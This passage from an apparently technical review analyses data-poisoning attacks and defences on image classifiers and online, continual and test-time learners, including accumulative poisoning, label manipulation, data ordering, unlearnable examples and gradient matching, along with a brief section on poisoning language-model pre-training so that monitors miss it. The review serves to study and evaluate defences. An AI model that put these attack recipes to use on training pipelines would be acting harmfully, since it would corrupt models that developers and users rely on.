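so the error moves towards Δ with every task. With Δ = 0.05, *c* = 0.9 and no error at the start, it is 0.033 after 10 tasks and 0.0497 after 50. The penalty can vary from task to task, but that doesn't help. A learner can keep the shift out for good only by making *c* approach 1 so quickly that it stops learning, and then it also keeps any error it began with.

No rule could do better using these measurements alone, because they look exactly like clean measurements of a number that is larger by Δ. A trusted baseline would be enough to tell the two apart.

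Although the theorem rules out convergence, the expected error in this example never exceeds Δ, so a small shift causes a small error that persists but is not amplified. A collapse like the one in accumulative poisoning requires something this model lacks, such as a later batch on which the loss is much steeper.

Perturbations that average to zero are easier to withstand. Averaging over *T* tasks can divide their variance by as much as *T*, so their effect fades unless the variance within each task grows at least in proportion to *T*. An attacker can still slow learning by concentrating the noise where the parameters are most sensitive to it. Hu and Duan derived a penalty that makes this sensitivity more even. On CIFAR-100, the penalty reduced the loss of accuracy when the attacker poisoned every task. The perturbation budget in that experiment would amount to about 0.07 per feature value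 if spread evenly over a task.

### Comparing each task with the one before

When attacks are rare, an unusually large update can come from a poisoned task or from a clean task that is correcting the damage of an earlier poisoned one. Hu and Duan's task-to-task verification avoids this confusion by combining the last two updates so that the influence of the model before them cancels out.

In the example with one number and a constant *c*, the calculation reduces to

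(latest update − *c* × previous update) / (1 − *c*) = latest measurement − previous measurement.

The score is the size of this difference, and it depends only on the two latest tasks. If the score is far above its recent average, the defender discards both tasks, since either could be the poisoned one, and restores the model to its state before them.

In the same formula, a shift Δ cancels if both tasks contain it, so the method cannot detect such a shift. A long attack can therefore raise the score only when it begins and when it ends, and even then a shift of 0.05 standard deviations would be too small to distinguish from the noise.

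Hu and Duan proved that when *K* of *T* tasks are poisoned, the final error is of order *K*²/*T*, multiplied by a factor that grows as the defender demands fewer false alarms. With ten poisoned tasks, *K*²/*T* is 1 if there are 100 tasks in total and 0.01 if there are 10,000. If the attacker poisons a tenth of all tasks, *K*²/*T* equals *T*/100, which grows without limit as the number of tasks increases, so the bound becomes useless.

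The experiments split the 50,000 training images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks of 500 images and poisoned 10 of the tasks. For CIFAR-100, a pretrained network turned each image into 768 feature values, and only a final linear layer was trained. The CIFAR-10 experiment trained a small convolutional network from scratch and flagged any score above 2.5 times the mean of the previous five scores. The method caught every attack on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy stayed comparable to that of training without an attack, whereas two standard continual-learning methods learned more slowly. Accuracy alone gave no clear sign of the poisoning.

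These attacks made large changes. On CIFAR-100, the attacker added 10 to each of the 768 feature values. The experiment therefore supports the method against rare, large shifts but provides no evidence about changes of a few brightness steps.

The proofs also rest on assumptions that differ from the conditions of image poisoning. The convergence guarantee for task-to-task verification assumes a linear model, tasks that all follow the same true relationship, and an attacker who alters only labels. For deep networks the cancellation is approximate, and full matrices of second derivatives are too large to store, so Hu and Duan kept only the diagonal entries in the CIFAR-10 test. Their categories of rare and frequent corruption describe what happens as the number of tasks grows without limit, so an accumulative phase of 1,000 updates in a finite run could count as either. The trigger batch also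 damages the model before later clean data can repair it.

### A sudden loss of accuracy when labels change

A small error in the parameters can still produce a large change in accuracy. *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) analyses this using a fixed teacher model that supplies the correct labels and a student model that learns from them one batch at a time. An attacker leaves the inputs alone and replaces each label *y* with (1 − *a*)*y* + *ay*\*, where *y*\* is the label the attacker wants the student to learn.

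Larger changes cost the attacker more. For a linear student and very large batches, the student eventually fits the altered labels and ends up a fraction *d* = *a* of the way from the teacher to the attacker's target. The attacker then minimises

½*Ca*² + ½(1 − *a*)²,

where *C* is the cost of changing labels. The minimum is at *d* = *a* = 1/(1 + *C*), which varies smoothly with the cost.

Accuracy can change abruptly while squared error changes gradually. If the attacker wants every answer reversed, the student's weights become 1 − 2*d* times the teacher's. As the cost *C* falls from 1.1 to 0.9, this factor goes from 0.05 to −0.05, and accuracy drops from 100% to 0% at *C* = 1, where the factor changes sign. Over the same range, the student's squared error, as a fraction of the error it would have at the attacker's target, rises only from 0.23 to 0.28. Monitoring squared error would therefore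 reveal a problem well before accuracy dropped.

The corruption at this threshold is large. With *C* = 1, the attacker moves every label halfway to its opposite, so a label of +1 becomes 0. The jump comes from converting a score into one of two classes, and it does not show that tiny changes are enough.

With smaller batches, the attacker can do more damage at the same cost. Margiotta and colleagues derived the average displacement for an attacker who chooses one value of *a* for each batch of *P* samples and looks only one step ahead:

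*d* = 1 / (*CP*/(*P* + 2) + 1).

At a cost of 1, the displacement is 0.75 for batches of one, 0.55 for batches of ten and 0.50 for very large batches. The attacker can tailor the change to a single sample, but has to use the same change for every sample in a larger batch. An attacker who can choose a separate change for each sample reaches 0.75 at any batch size. This case is more relevant to altered images, because each image can receive its own perturbation, so large batches would offer little protection.

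Controlling only part of each batch weakens the attack considerably. For large batches, controlling a share ρ of the samples has the same effect as raising the cost from *C* to *C*/ρ. When *C* = 1, an attacker who controls 10% of the samples displaces the student by only 0.09.

In Margiotta and colleagues' simulations with linear students, an attacker that looked one step ahead did almost as well as one that knew the whole future stream. The one-step attacker gives the next step extra weight to stand in for everything that follows, so a suitable weight can replace some of the planning. In the linear case, this was about 50 times the normal weight. Zhang and colleagues' greedy attacker did badly, but it had a different objective.

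In further tests on two pairs of image classes, the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST and cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, all four models lost accuracy abruptly once the attacker's cost fell below a critical value. Smaller batches again made the attack more effective. In the two deep networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, only the last layer was trained. The formulas assume a linear student and independent, normally distributed inputs, but photographs are not distributed this way. There was no defence against the attack, and an attacker who must keep labels correct could not use it.

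### How the effect of poison can grow with training time

In Hu and Duan's example, the error approaches a ceiling. How long that takes depends on the curvature of the loss. If poison adds a constant push *g* to the gradient in a direction with curvature λ, then after training time *T* it has displaced the parameter by

*g*(1 − e^(−λ*T*))/λ.

In a steep direction, the displacement soon levels off at *g*/λ, the push divided by the curvature, but in a flat direction it keeps growing almost in proportion to the time *T*. With a push of 0.001 and a curvature of 0.1, the displacement levels off at 0.01. With the same push and a curvature of 0.0001, it reaches 0.95 after 1,000 units of time and eventually levels off near 10. Movement in the flat direction hardly affects clean performance, so the displacement of 0.95 raises the clean loss by only about 0.00005.

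Halder, Dey and Pehlevan built a theory of language-model training on this mechanism in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (2026). If a model has many nearly flat directions, longer training lets the poison act through more of them, and its total influence grows as a power of training time. The poison could move such a model's parameters far without alerting a monitor. That would be dangerous if a later batch had a steep loss in the same direction, as in the two-parameter example of accumulative poisoning, but the theory does not include such a batch.

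They also proved that if the losses are smooth and the clean loss curves upwards in every direction from its minimum, a small share of poisoned data moves the parameters in proportion to that share and normally raises the clean loss in proportion to the share's square. Halving the share then cuts the increase in clean loss to a quarter. Deep networks often violate the curvature condition, because many combined changes to their parameters barely affect the loss.

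In Halder and colleagues' training runs on language models, the damage grew as a non-integer power of the poisoned share, not as the square law predicts, and the power changed with model size and during training. They can derive such powers exactly only in a simplified linear model. Their explanation for language models depends on assumptions about curvature, which they checked numerically on a model with 168 million parameters. It also depends on the training time happening to suit the poisoned share. They did not study image networks.

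## Experiments on simulated data streams

The proofs show how a small push can build up, but not how far small pixel changes will push a real image network. Pang and colleagues measured this on simulated data streams made from CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on batches of 100 images at a constant learning rate of 0.1. After a burn-in phase of 40 clean epochs on CIFAR-10, the model classified 83.38% of test images correctly. The attacker then took over the incoming batches and could read the model's parameters before every update.

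The experiments measure damage by the single-step drop, which is how many percentage points of test accuracy the model loses in its one update on the trigger batch. This suits an attack meant to do its damage before a monitor can react, but it leaves out any accuracy lost during the accumulative phase and doesn't show how long the damage lasts. Without any attack, one update on a clean batch raised accuracy by 0.69 points, so a drop of about one point means little.

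### Altered images

The table gives the single-step drop, in percentage points, when the attacker altered images within a perturbation budget. Each row adds something to the one above it.

| What the attacker does | 8/255 | 16/255 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters only the trigger batch | 1.27 | 2.53 | 2.86 |
| Adds an accumulative phase | 3.31 | 3.54 | 6.91 |
| Keeps improving the trigger batch during that phase | 5.26 | 8.92 | 11.04 |
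| Raises the optimizer's momentum | 6.72 | 11.09 | 11.99 |

With everything combined, accuracy dropped about five times as much as with the trigger batch alone at 8/255, and about four times as much at 16/255. The model had also lost around 3 points before the trigger batch arrived. Its final accuracy was 74.05% at 8/255 and 69.08% at 16/255. The loss is large and fast, but the model still classifies most images correctly.

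The last row depends on the momentum setting, which a supplier of images does not control. At the usual momentum of 0.9, an earlier gradient's contribution shrinks by 10% with every later update. Pang and colleagues raised momentum to 1.1 during the accumulative phase, so the contribution grows by 10% instead. After 50 updates, it would be 117 times its original size. Anyone who can change this setting already controls the training program and has easier ways to ruin the model. The best figures for altered images alone are therefore 5.26 points at 8/255 and 8.92 points at 16/255.

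The attacker can also leave the trigger batch unaltered. After an accumulative phase, one update on clean images caused a drop of 3.95 points, about the same as an update on a trigger batch that the attacker had altered before the phase began. Those alterations were designed for the model's earlier parameters, which had since changed. Altering the trigger batch clearly helped only when the attacker kept adjusting it to the changing model.

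The attack's effect also depends on the network's design. ResNet-18 normally uses batch normalization, which rescales the network's internal values by their mean and spread over the current batch. Pang and colleagues repeated the experiment with group normalization, which rescales each image's values separately. The trigger batch alone lowered accuracy by 3.66 points at 8/255 and 4.53 at 16/255, while the full attack lowered it by 7.02 and 9.10. The preparation only about doubled the damage in this network, mostly because the unprepared model was already more vulnerable.

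### How much of the stream the attacker alters

The attacker altered every image in the runs above. Pang and colleagues also tried altering smaller shares of each batch. The drops are again in percentage points.

| Share of each batch altered | 100% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger batch | 6.67 | 4.92 | 3.11 | 2.11 | 2.15 |
| Trigger batch improved throughout | 12.03 | 9.99 | 8.25 | 6.48 | 6.23 |

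When the attacker kept improving the trigger batch, altering ten images per batch did about half as much damage as altering all hundred. The relation is noisy, though, and altering 60 images lowered accuracy by 12.40 points, slightly more than altering all hundred. Some of these attacks would also have been easier to notice. With every image altered, accuracy had already fallen to 77.98% before the trigger batch arrived, below the 80% floor that Pang and colleagues give as an example for CIFAR-10.

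The paper gives no pixel limit for these runs. The drops for fully altered batches are close to those with a budget of 0.1 in the main experiment, so the table probably overstates what an attacker could do under a limit of 8/255 or 16/255.

The paper's poisoning ratio of 4.76%, from two fully poisoned epochs out of 42, understates the attacker's share. With a burn-in phase of 100 epochs, the ratio would fall to 1.96%, although the attacker would have to do the same amount of work. The ratio also doesn't show that the attacker controls 1,000 consecutive batches, or 100,000 images counting repeats. An outsider who supplied 4.76% of the images at random times would have far less control.

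Pang and colleagues also illustrate the ratio with a run in which the attacker altered only gradients, not images. They treated each of the 100 images in a batch as a separate client, and with the recovered-offset trick one dishonest client was enough. The ratio would then be about 0.05% by the same formula. This small number reflects how much one participant can change an unprotected sum, not how many photographs an attacker would need.

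### Manipulated gradients

The most quoted figure comes from a simulation of federated learning in which Pang and colleagues computed gradients on separate small groups of images and let the attacker replace those gradients. After 1,000 accumulative updates, the model's accuracy was still 82.09%. One update on a clean trigger batch then reduced it to 27.66%, a drop of 54.43 points. When the attacker altered images instead of gradients, an update on a clean trigger batch reduced accuracy by 3.95 points.

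In the run that produced the larger figure, the attacker altered only gradients. The paper's opening pages present that figure as a result about real-time data, next to a description of attacks on images, so readers could easily think that barely visible changes to photographs caused the collapse.

Longer preparation made the model more fragile. The table shows accuracy after the trigger update, again with manipulated gradients. Random guessing among the ten classes would give 10% accuracy.

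| Accumulative updates | 50 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean trigger batch | 84.12% | 63.02% | 41.71% |
| Poisoned trigger batch | 68.68% | 34.36% | 15.59% |

With a clean trigger batch, the attack did no harm after 50 updates. When the attacker also poisoned the trigger batch, the attack did more damage after 200 updates than it did after 500 with a clean one.

A longer burn-in phase, with 100 clean epochs instead of 40, brought the model's accuracy to about 90% but did not make it safe. Pang and colleagues then repeated the gradient attack with every entry of the gradient limited to 1. With λ = 0.02, the weight that balances fragility against accuracy, the trigger update reduced accuracy to 25.45%, compared with 38.37% after the shorter burn-in. The longer burn-in helped only at λ = 0.01, where accuracy ended at 80.35% instead of 43.62%. It protected the model better against a direct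 attack without preparation. With every entry limited to 10, the strongest direct attack left accuracy at 84.45% after the longer burn-in and 10.18% after the shorter one.

It is less clear whether the MNIST experiment altered images or gradients. After 10 clean epochs and 200 accumulative updates, the accuracy of a model that normally scores about 98% fell to 22.49%. The table's caption gives a perturbation constraint of 16/255, which suggests altered images. But the table uses the same loss scaling and clipping settings as the CIFAR-10 gradient experiments, and the paper discusses them together. A fall of about 76 points would also be very different from the image results on CIFAR-10, so it is safer to count the MNIST figure as a gradient result.

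### How well clipping worked

A direct attacker can multiply the loss on the trigger batch by 50, which makes its gradient 50 times as long. Clipping removes most of that advantage. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the trigger update for this attack and an accumulative one (λ = 0.02, clean trigger batch), with several limits on the length of the gradient.

| Maximum gradient length | None | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
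|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | 10.18% | 72.07% | 83.14% | 83.66% |
| Accumulative attack | 21.73% | 27.66% | 69.54% | 80.98% |

Without clipping, the direct attack did more damage, so an attacker who can send gradients of any size does not need an accumulative phase. With a clipping limit of 10, a direct attacker gains nothing by scaling the loss by 50 instead of 20, because both gradients are clipped to the same length. The accumulative attacker, however, has already moved the model to a state where a gradient of ordinary length does great harm.

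The accumulative attack combines the effects of many updates. At a learning rate of 0.1 and ignoring momentum, a thousand updates clipped to length 1 could together move the parameters by up to 100. Clipping to 0.1 lowers this maximum to 10, and the attack had little effect at that limit.

Limiting each entry of the gradient protected the model less than limiting the gradient's length. When no entry could exceed 0.1, the accumulative attack still lowered accuracy to 74.78%, compared with 82.95% under the direct attack. ResNet-18 has roughly 11 million parameters, so a gradient within this limit can still have a length of about 330.

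Pang and colleagues' training curves confirm that clipping slows learning on clean data. Limiting the length to 0.1 would have nearly stopped their attack, but also kept every honest update from moving the parameters by more than 0.01. They clipped only the sum of the clients' gradients in these tests, so the table doesn't show how well it would work for a server to clip each client's gradient first.

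### What full access leaves open

The simulated attacker has advantages that few outsiders would have. They read the parameters before each of 1,000 updates, know the trigger batch from the beginning, and have validation images from the same source as the test images. In the gradient experiments, they also know the program's random seeds.

The stream is also artificial. It consists of CIFAR-10 training images that the model has already seen for 40 epochs, so nothing changes over time except through the attack. In a real service, new users and cameras would change the model in ways the attacker could not foresee, which might spoil the attacker's preparation or hide it.

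A success under these conditions proves that fragile states exist and that an attacker can steer a model into one, but it does not show how often an outsider would succeed. On images, an attacker with full access achieved only 8.92 points at 16/255 without changing the momentum setting, so a less informed attacker using the same method on the same model should do worse. A better search might still achieve more.

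Zhu and colleagues ran the attack again in 2023 to test a defence that compares a model with its earlier versions. Other experiments have given the attacker less access to the model, but usually more freedom in some other way.

### Changing only the order

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) studies the extreme case of a perturbation budget of zero. The attacker leaves every image and label unaltered and changes only the order in which the training program receives them. It cannot see the model. During the first epoch, it leaves the order unchanged and trains a small substitute network on the same data. After that, it ranks the examples by their loss on the substitute and feeds them to the real model in a harmful order.

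Order matters because each update changes the point at which training computes the next gradient. After *N* updates from the parameters θ₁, with gradients *g* and second-derivative matrices *H* all taken at θ₁,

θ_{N+1} ≈ θ₁ − β Σⱼ gⱼ + β² Σⱼ Σ_{k<j} Hⱼ gₖ.

Only the second sum depends on the order of the batches, because it contains only pairs in which batch *k* came before batch *j*. For example, a model has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0, and a learning rate of 0.1. Batch A has the loss ½(θ − 1)² and batch B the loss 2.5(θ + 1)². Training on A and then B brings θ to −0.45, and the reverse order brings it to −0.35. The first-order estimate is −0.4 for both orders.

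A single swap makes little difference, but the attacker can arrange every batch for many epochs. The table gives the test accuracy of the best model from each run, as a range over four harmful orderings. AG News is a set of news texts labeled by topic.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Whole batches reordered | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
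| Examples moved between batches | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |

Reordering whole batches did moderate damage to the image models and practically none to the text model. Moving examples between batches did far more damage, because a batch of only easy or only difficult images has a gradient unlike the average. On images, the best models in the last row come from the first epoch, when the attacker was only observing. In almost all later epochs, accuracy was no better than guessing.

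Interfering with a single epoch could have lasting effects. When Shumailov and colleagues attacked only the tenth epoch, filling each batch with images of one class, the model needed more than 90 further epochs to recover. A milder attack that ordered whole batches from low to high loss in that epoch still left the model performing about 3% worse at epoch 100.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor using only clean data. The attacker computes the gradient that images with a backdoor pattern would produce, then searches 300 random batches of ordinary images for one with a similar gradient. When the attacker had access to the model and used a flag-like pattern covering the whole image, 91% of marked test images received the attacker's label in the most successful setting, though results varied widely between target classes. Without access, the figure was between 49% and 68%, depending on the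 batch size. For a pattern of nine white lines, it was 34% with access and under 18% without.

Inspecting pixels or labels could not catch these attacks, because nothing in the images has changed. But the attacker needs control of the software or storage that delivers the data, and contributing photographs does not give them that control. They also need a stored dataset to choose from. On a stream that the model sees only once, contributors can choose when to submit their own images but cannot reorder everyone else's.

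### Attacks on test-time adaptation

In test-time adaptation, a model keeps learning from the images it is asked to classify. This helps when conditions change, for example when a camera starts to produce noisier pictures. The images have no labels, so the model learns from its own predictions. Tent, a common method, adjusts the normalization layers to make the model's predictions more confident. Because the model learns from the images users submit, an attacker who submits misleading ones can affect the answers that other users receive.

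Early experiments suggested that models that adapt at test time are easy to poison. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) reports large losses of accuracy even when only a small share of the incoming samples was poisoned. Adapting to clean samples first made the models more robust, but they were still vulnerable. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends the threat to federated learning, where each device adapts a shared model to its own data.

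Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argued that earlier work had exaggerated the danger by giving attackers too much access. Their attacker knows the original model but cannot read its current parameters or see other users' images, and has to mix poisoned images into the stream while the model is adapting. The attacker therefore trains a copy of the model to imitate the live model's answers to the attacker's queries. Against Tent, attacks computed on the copy produced an error rate of 73.86%, compared with 73.62% for attacks computed on the live model, so full access gave the attacker almost no advantage, at least in this setting.

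The results depended heavily on the adaptation method. Su and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with artificially corrupted images, and measured errors on other users' unaltered submissions. Their strongest attack raised Tent's error rate from 19.72% to 73.86%, compared with 43.81% for a model that never adapted. CoTTA, a method that averages the model's parameters over time and compares its predictions on several versions of each image, rose only from 16.46% to 18.34% under the worst of seven attacks. In a separate test, they added safeguards to plain confidence-raising. Ignoring images with uncertain predictions cut the error rate from 73.86% to 35.86%, and adding randomly altered copies of each image cut it to 20.05%.

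However, these attackers could make large changes to each pixel value, up to 0.3 or about 76 brightness steps, and they poisoned half of the stream. CoTTA's robustness under such loose limits is encouraging, but we can infer little from Tent's collapse about how it would fare against an attacker limited to 8 or 16 steps.

Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, used a budget of 8/255, with perturbations computed on a separate model. They tested a ResNet-18 on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Tent's average accuracy fell from 85.35% to 53.08% when half the images in the stream were altered, and to 27.83% when all were. But they measured accuracy on the altered images, which can cause errors even in a model that never updates. Without adaptation, the same network's accuracy fell from about 80% to 38%. Most of Tent's loss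 was therefore ordinary misclassification, and poisoning can account for only part of the rest.

An attacker may also seek a specific error rather than general failure. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack meant to make the model assign a target label to images with a chosen pattern, such as a small patch, while everything else looks normal. The attacker knows only the original model and alters their own submissions by at most 16/255. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded on 79% to 96% of images with the pattern, depending on the pattern and the adaptation method. Without the attack, about 3% of these images received the target label.

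This result does not require a long build-up, because the attacker's images and the marked images arrive in the same batch, and the service updates the model on that batch before it answers. The attack is also closer to a backdoor than to accumulative poisoning, since someone has to place the pattern on other people's images. Averaging the parameters over time, as CoTTA does, cut the success rate to about 13%. When Nguyen and Nguyen blurred, cropped and flipped the attacker's images, the rate rose again to about 41%, even though they had not optimized the attack against the averaging. Su and colleagues' good results for CoTTA may therefore not hold against an attacker who prepares for it.

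### Continual training with labels and records

*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) considers a model that learns a series of tasks without keeping the old data. The attacker has no access to the trained model and can reach the data of only one task, but can poison all of it. This defeats the many defences that assume most of the data they examine is clean, even though the poisoned share of the whole series can be small.

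*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack on world models, which predict the results of actions so that a robot or other agent can plan. Developers train these models once, then keep adapting them to records collected during deployment. The attacker first searches for a harmful model close to the clean one, then alters a limited share of the records so that the training gradient points towards the harmful model. The accumulative attacker similarly turns each batch's gradient towards a target direction.

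The altered records made agents perform much worse on several simulated control tasks. The records also got past the detectors that Hu and colleagues tried, including one that adds up small deviations over time, though nobody had tuned those detectors to this attack. The main experiments again gave the attacker the model's original parameters. The attacker changed the model's internal encoding of an action's recorded outcome, so a limit on pixel values has no direct equivalent.

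## Experiments on fixed training sets

On a fixed training set, the attacker cannot adjust the images to the model during training and doesn't know the model's random starting parameters, the order of the images, or the random crops and flips that training programs usually apply. The attacker therefore needs perturbations that affect almost any model in the same way, and computes them on a substitute model. The advantage for the attacker is that the model trains on the altered images in every epoch.

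### Noise that is easier to learn than the picture

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, altered photographs so that a network learns almost nothing from them. They did this to protect people who don't want companies to train on their pictures, which is also the aim of image-cloaking tools for artists. The method is still an availability attack, because a model trained on such images becomes less accurate.

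Attackers usually look for pixel changes that raise the loss. Huang and colleagues looked for changes that lower it:

minimise L(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) over both θ and δ, with no entry of δ larger than ε.

The search uses a perturbation budget of 8/255 and alternates between two steps. A substitute model trains briefly on the altered images, and then projected gradient descent changes the pixels to further reduce the loss on the correct labels. The search stops when the substitute model makes hardly any errors on the altered images.

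The linear classifier from the beginning shows why a low loss slows learning. For an image labelled +1 with score *s*, a training step multiplies the image by the learning rate and by 1/(1 + e^*s*), then adds the result to the weights. At a score of 2, the second factor is 0.12. With weights of size 0.01, a perturbation of 8/255 aligned to favour the correct label raises the score to 2.96, and the factor drops to 0.05. The image now moves the weights less than half as far, and part of that movement strengthens their response to the perturbation.

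The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on unaltered test images, rounded to whole percentages, when every training image carried the noise.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95% | 71% | 96% |
| Separate noise for each image | 20% | 15% | 8% |
| One noise pattern per class | 16% | 4% | 9% |

The noise was generated with a ResNet-18 but also worked on other networks. With separate noise for each image, a DenseNet-121 reached 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a VGG-11 reached 29%.

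Huang and colleagues also tested random noise. The network learned normally when each image had its own random pattern, but accuracy on clean images eventually collapsed when all 5,000 images of a class shared one. This is what one would expect if a repeated pattern builds up in the weights while unrelated patterns mostly cancel. The collapse came only after about 15 epochs, so a developer could avoid it by stopping training early. The noise that lowers the loss was effective throughout training.

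An attacker can also protect a single class. After Huang and colleagues altered only the bird pictures in CIFAR-10, the model failed to recognise most birds but did about as well as before on the other classes. They also altered the photographs of 50 people in a face collection that included 10,525 other people. A model trained on this collection recognised the 50 people in 16% of unaltered photographs, compared with 86% for the others. But a system that checks whether two photographs show the same person still worked well on the 50, because it could use the other people's photographs to learn how to compare faces.

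### Noise that carries features of another class

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, did the opposite and raised the loss. They trained a substitute model on clean data, froze it, and searched for perturbations that made it misclassify each training image. Every image kept its correct label. In a second version, they pushed all images of one class towards the same wrong class, for example hens towards ostriches.

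These are ordinary attacks on an already trained model, and the search for perturbations does not simulate later training. The table gives the accuracy of new ResNet-18 models trained on the perturbed images. ImageNet contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Perturbation of all training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.56% | 66.56% |
| 4/255, towards any wrong class | 40.14% | 45.07% |
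| 8/255, towards any wrong class | 6.25% | 36.63% |
| 4/255, towards one chosen class | 23.79% | 3.57% |
| 8/255, towards one chosen class | 7.25% | 1.45% |

Random noise of 8/255 left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 90.52%, so the size of the changes explains little of the damage. An accuracy of 6.25% is worse than random guessing among ten classes, which suggests that the models learned something systematic and wrong.

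Fowl and colleagues found that the perturbations contained useful information about the wrong class. A dog picture pushed towards "cat" contains faint features that networks use to recognise cats. A model that trains on it with the label "dog" connects those features with dogs, and later calls real cats dogs. Consistent with this, the new models confused the same pairs of classes that the attack had used. When Fowl and colleagues gave each altered image the label that the substitute model assigned to it, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

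Huang and colleagues had also tried noise that raises the loss, and found that it did little harm when each image had its own noise. They ran 20 search steps to find the noise, whereas Fowl and colleagues ran 250 and simulated random crops and flips during the search. This may explain why their results differed.

Developers cannot detect this attack from training accuracy. A ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of the altered training images correctly but only 6.16% of the same images without the perturbations. A developer who tests the finished model on trusted images would notice the low accuracy at once.

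### When part of the data stays clean

All these collapses required the attacker to alter every image, or every image of a class. The next table compares training on the clean images alone with training on clean and altered images together. Both experiments used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255.

| Share of images altered | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: clean images alone | 93.75% | 84.30% | – |
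| Huang and colleagues: clean and altered | 94.38% | 86.85% | 19.93% |
| Fowl and colleagues: clean images alone | 93.90% | 87.90% | – |
| Fowl and colleagues: clean and altered | 93.65% | 88.23% | 6.25% |

With 80% of the images altered, the models did about as well as if those images had been deleted. Keeping even a tenth of the data clean was enough to prevent a collapse in accuracy. With 90% altered, Fowl and colleagues' model reached 85.34% accuracy, slightly more than the 82.30% it reached when trained on the clean tenth alone.

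A likely reason is that clean images don't contain the noise, so a model that relies on it gets them wrong. Their loss and gradients then stay large until the model learns what the images show. This also explains why the attack on birds worked even though nine tenths of the training set was clean. The set had no clean bird images to correct the model.

At least one paper reports an exception. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), a model trained on only the clean half of a dataset reached 91.16% accuracy, and adding an unlearnable half lowered this to 69.68%. The result contradicts the table only if the perturbations were about as small as those the table covers.

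### Later tests of unlearnable examples

The early experiments trained networks from random starting parameters. Many developers instead take a model pretrained on a large collection such as ImageNet and fine-tune it on their own images. In 2026, two groups found that starting from a pretrained model removes much of the poisoning's effect.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images altered by up to 8/255. The network reached 84.10% accuracy with unaltered data and 61.82% with Huang and colleagues' noise. A network that started from random parameters reached only 16.42% with the same noise. A later method, designed to transfer between training procedures, was even less effective against the pretrained network, which reached 82.72%, although a network trained from random parameters reached only 10.67%. Results also varied between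 pretrained networks, with one method reducing accuracy to 23.17% for ResNet-18 but only to 71.42% for ResNet-50.

When Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, the noise gradually regained its effect. They argue that a pretrained model already has features that connect pictures with labels, so it relies less on the noise as a shortcut.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, froze different parts of a pretrained ResNet-18 during fine-tuning and found that the early layers mattered most. One kind of noise held accuracy to 13.91% when nothing was frozen. Accuracy was 79.27% with the first two of the network's four blocks frozen, and 12.41% with the last two frozen. Wang and colleagues suggest that early layers trained on natural photographs respond weakly to patterns not found in such photographs, and that these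 layers keep filtering out the noise if they cannot change.

An attacker can compute the noise on a pretrained model instead. Wang and colleagues found that this helps, but that the noise transfers poorly to models with different pretrained parameters. Li and colleagues did better by changing the objective as well. They trained a substitute model on correctly labelled images while adjusting each class's noise so that adding it to a picture of any other class made the model predict the noise's class. The noise therefore had to outweigh the picture's content in the model's prediction. This noise cut the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40%, so pretraining is not a dependable defence against an attacker who expects it.

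Even this stronger noise failed when some of the training data remained clean. With 90% of the images altered, the model reached 71.88% accuracy, compared with 67.57% when trained on only the clean 10%. None of the six methods that Li and colleagues tested at 90% did better.

The choice of network can also weaken the effect. According to *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), several well-known methods that work on modern deep networks work poorly on shallow ones with two or three layers.

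Developers can also defend themselves with adversarial training, which makes new changes to the images at every training step to raise the current model's loss. Against Fowl and colleagues' perturbations of 8/255, this restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 83.01%. However, it takes a lot of computation, and on ImageNet it lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13% to 47.91% even without an attack. Saving the images as heavily compressed JPEG files takes less computation, and it removed the effect of Huang and colleagues' noise on the pretrained model. It made much less difference to Li and colleagues' noise until the compression was strong enough to visibly damage the images.

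### Gradient matching

An attacker who wants one particular error needs far fewer images. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an attacker who wants a luggage scanner to classify one particular suitcase as safe. Adding a picture of the suitcase with the label "safe" to the training data would train the scanner to make this error. A person who checks the labels would reject that picture, so the attacker imitates its gradient instead.

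Let *x*\* be the target image and *y*\* the label the attacker wants. The attacker picks some training images that already have the label *y*\* and chooses small perturbations δᵢ to minimise

1 − cos( ∇L(*x*\*, *y*\*; θ), Σᵢ ∇L(*x*ᵢ + δᵢ, *y*\*; θ) ).

The cosine measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Geiping and colleagues ignore the lengths of the gradients because these vary enormously during training.

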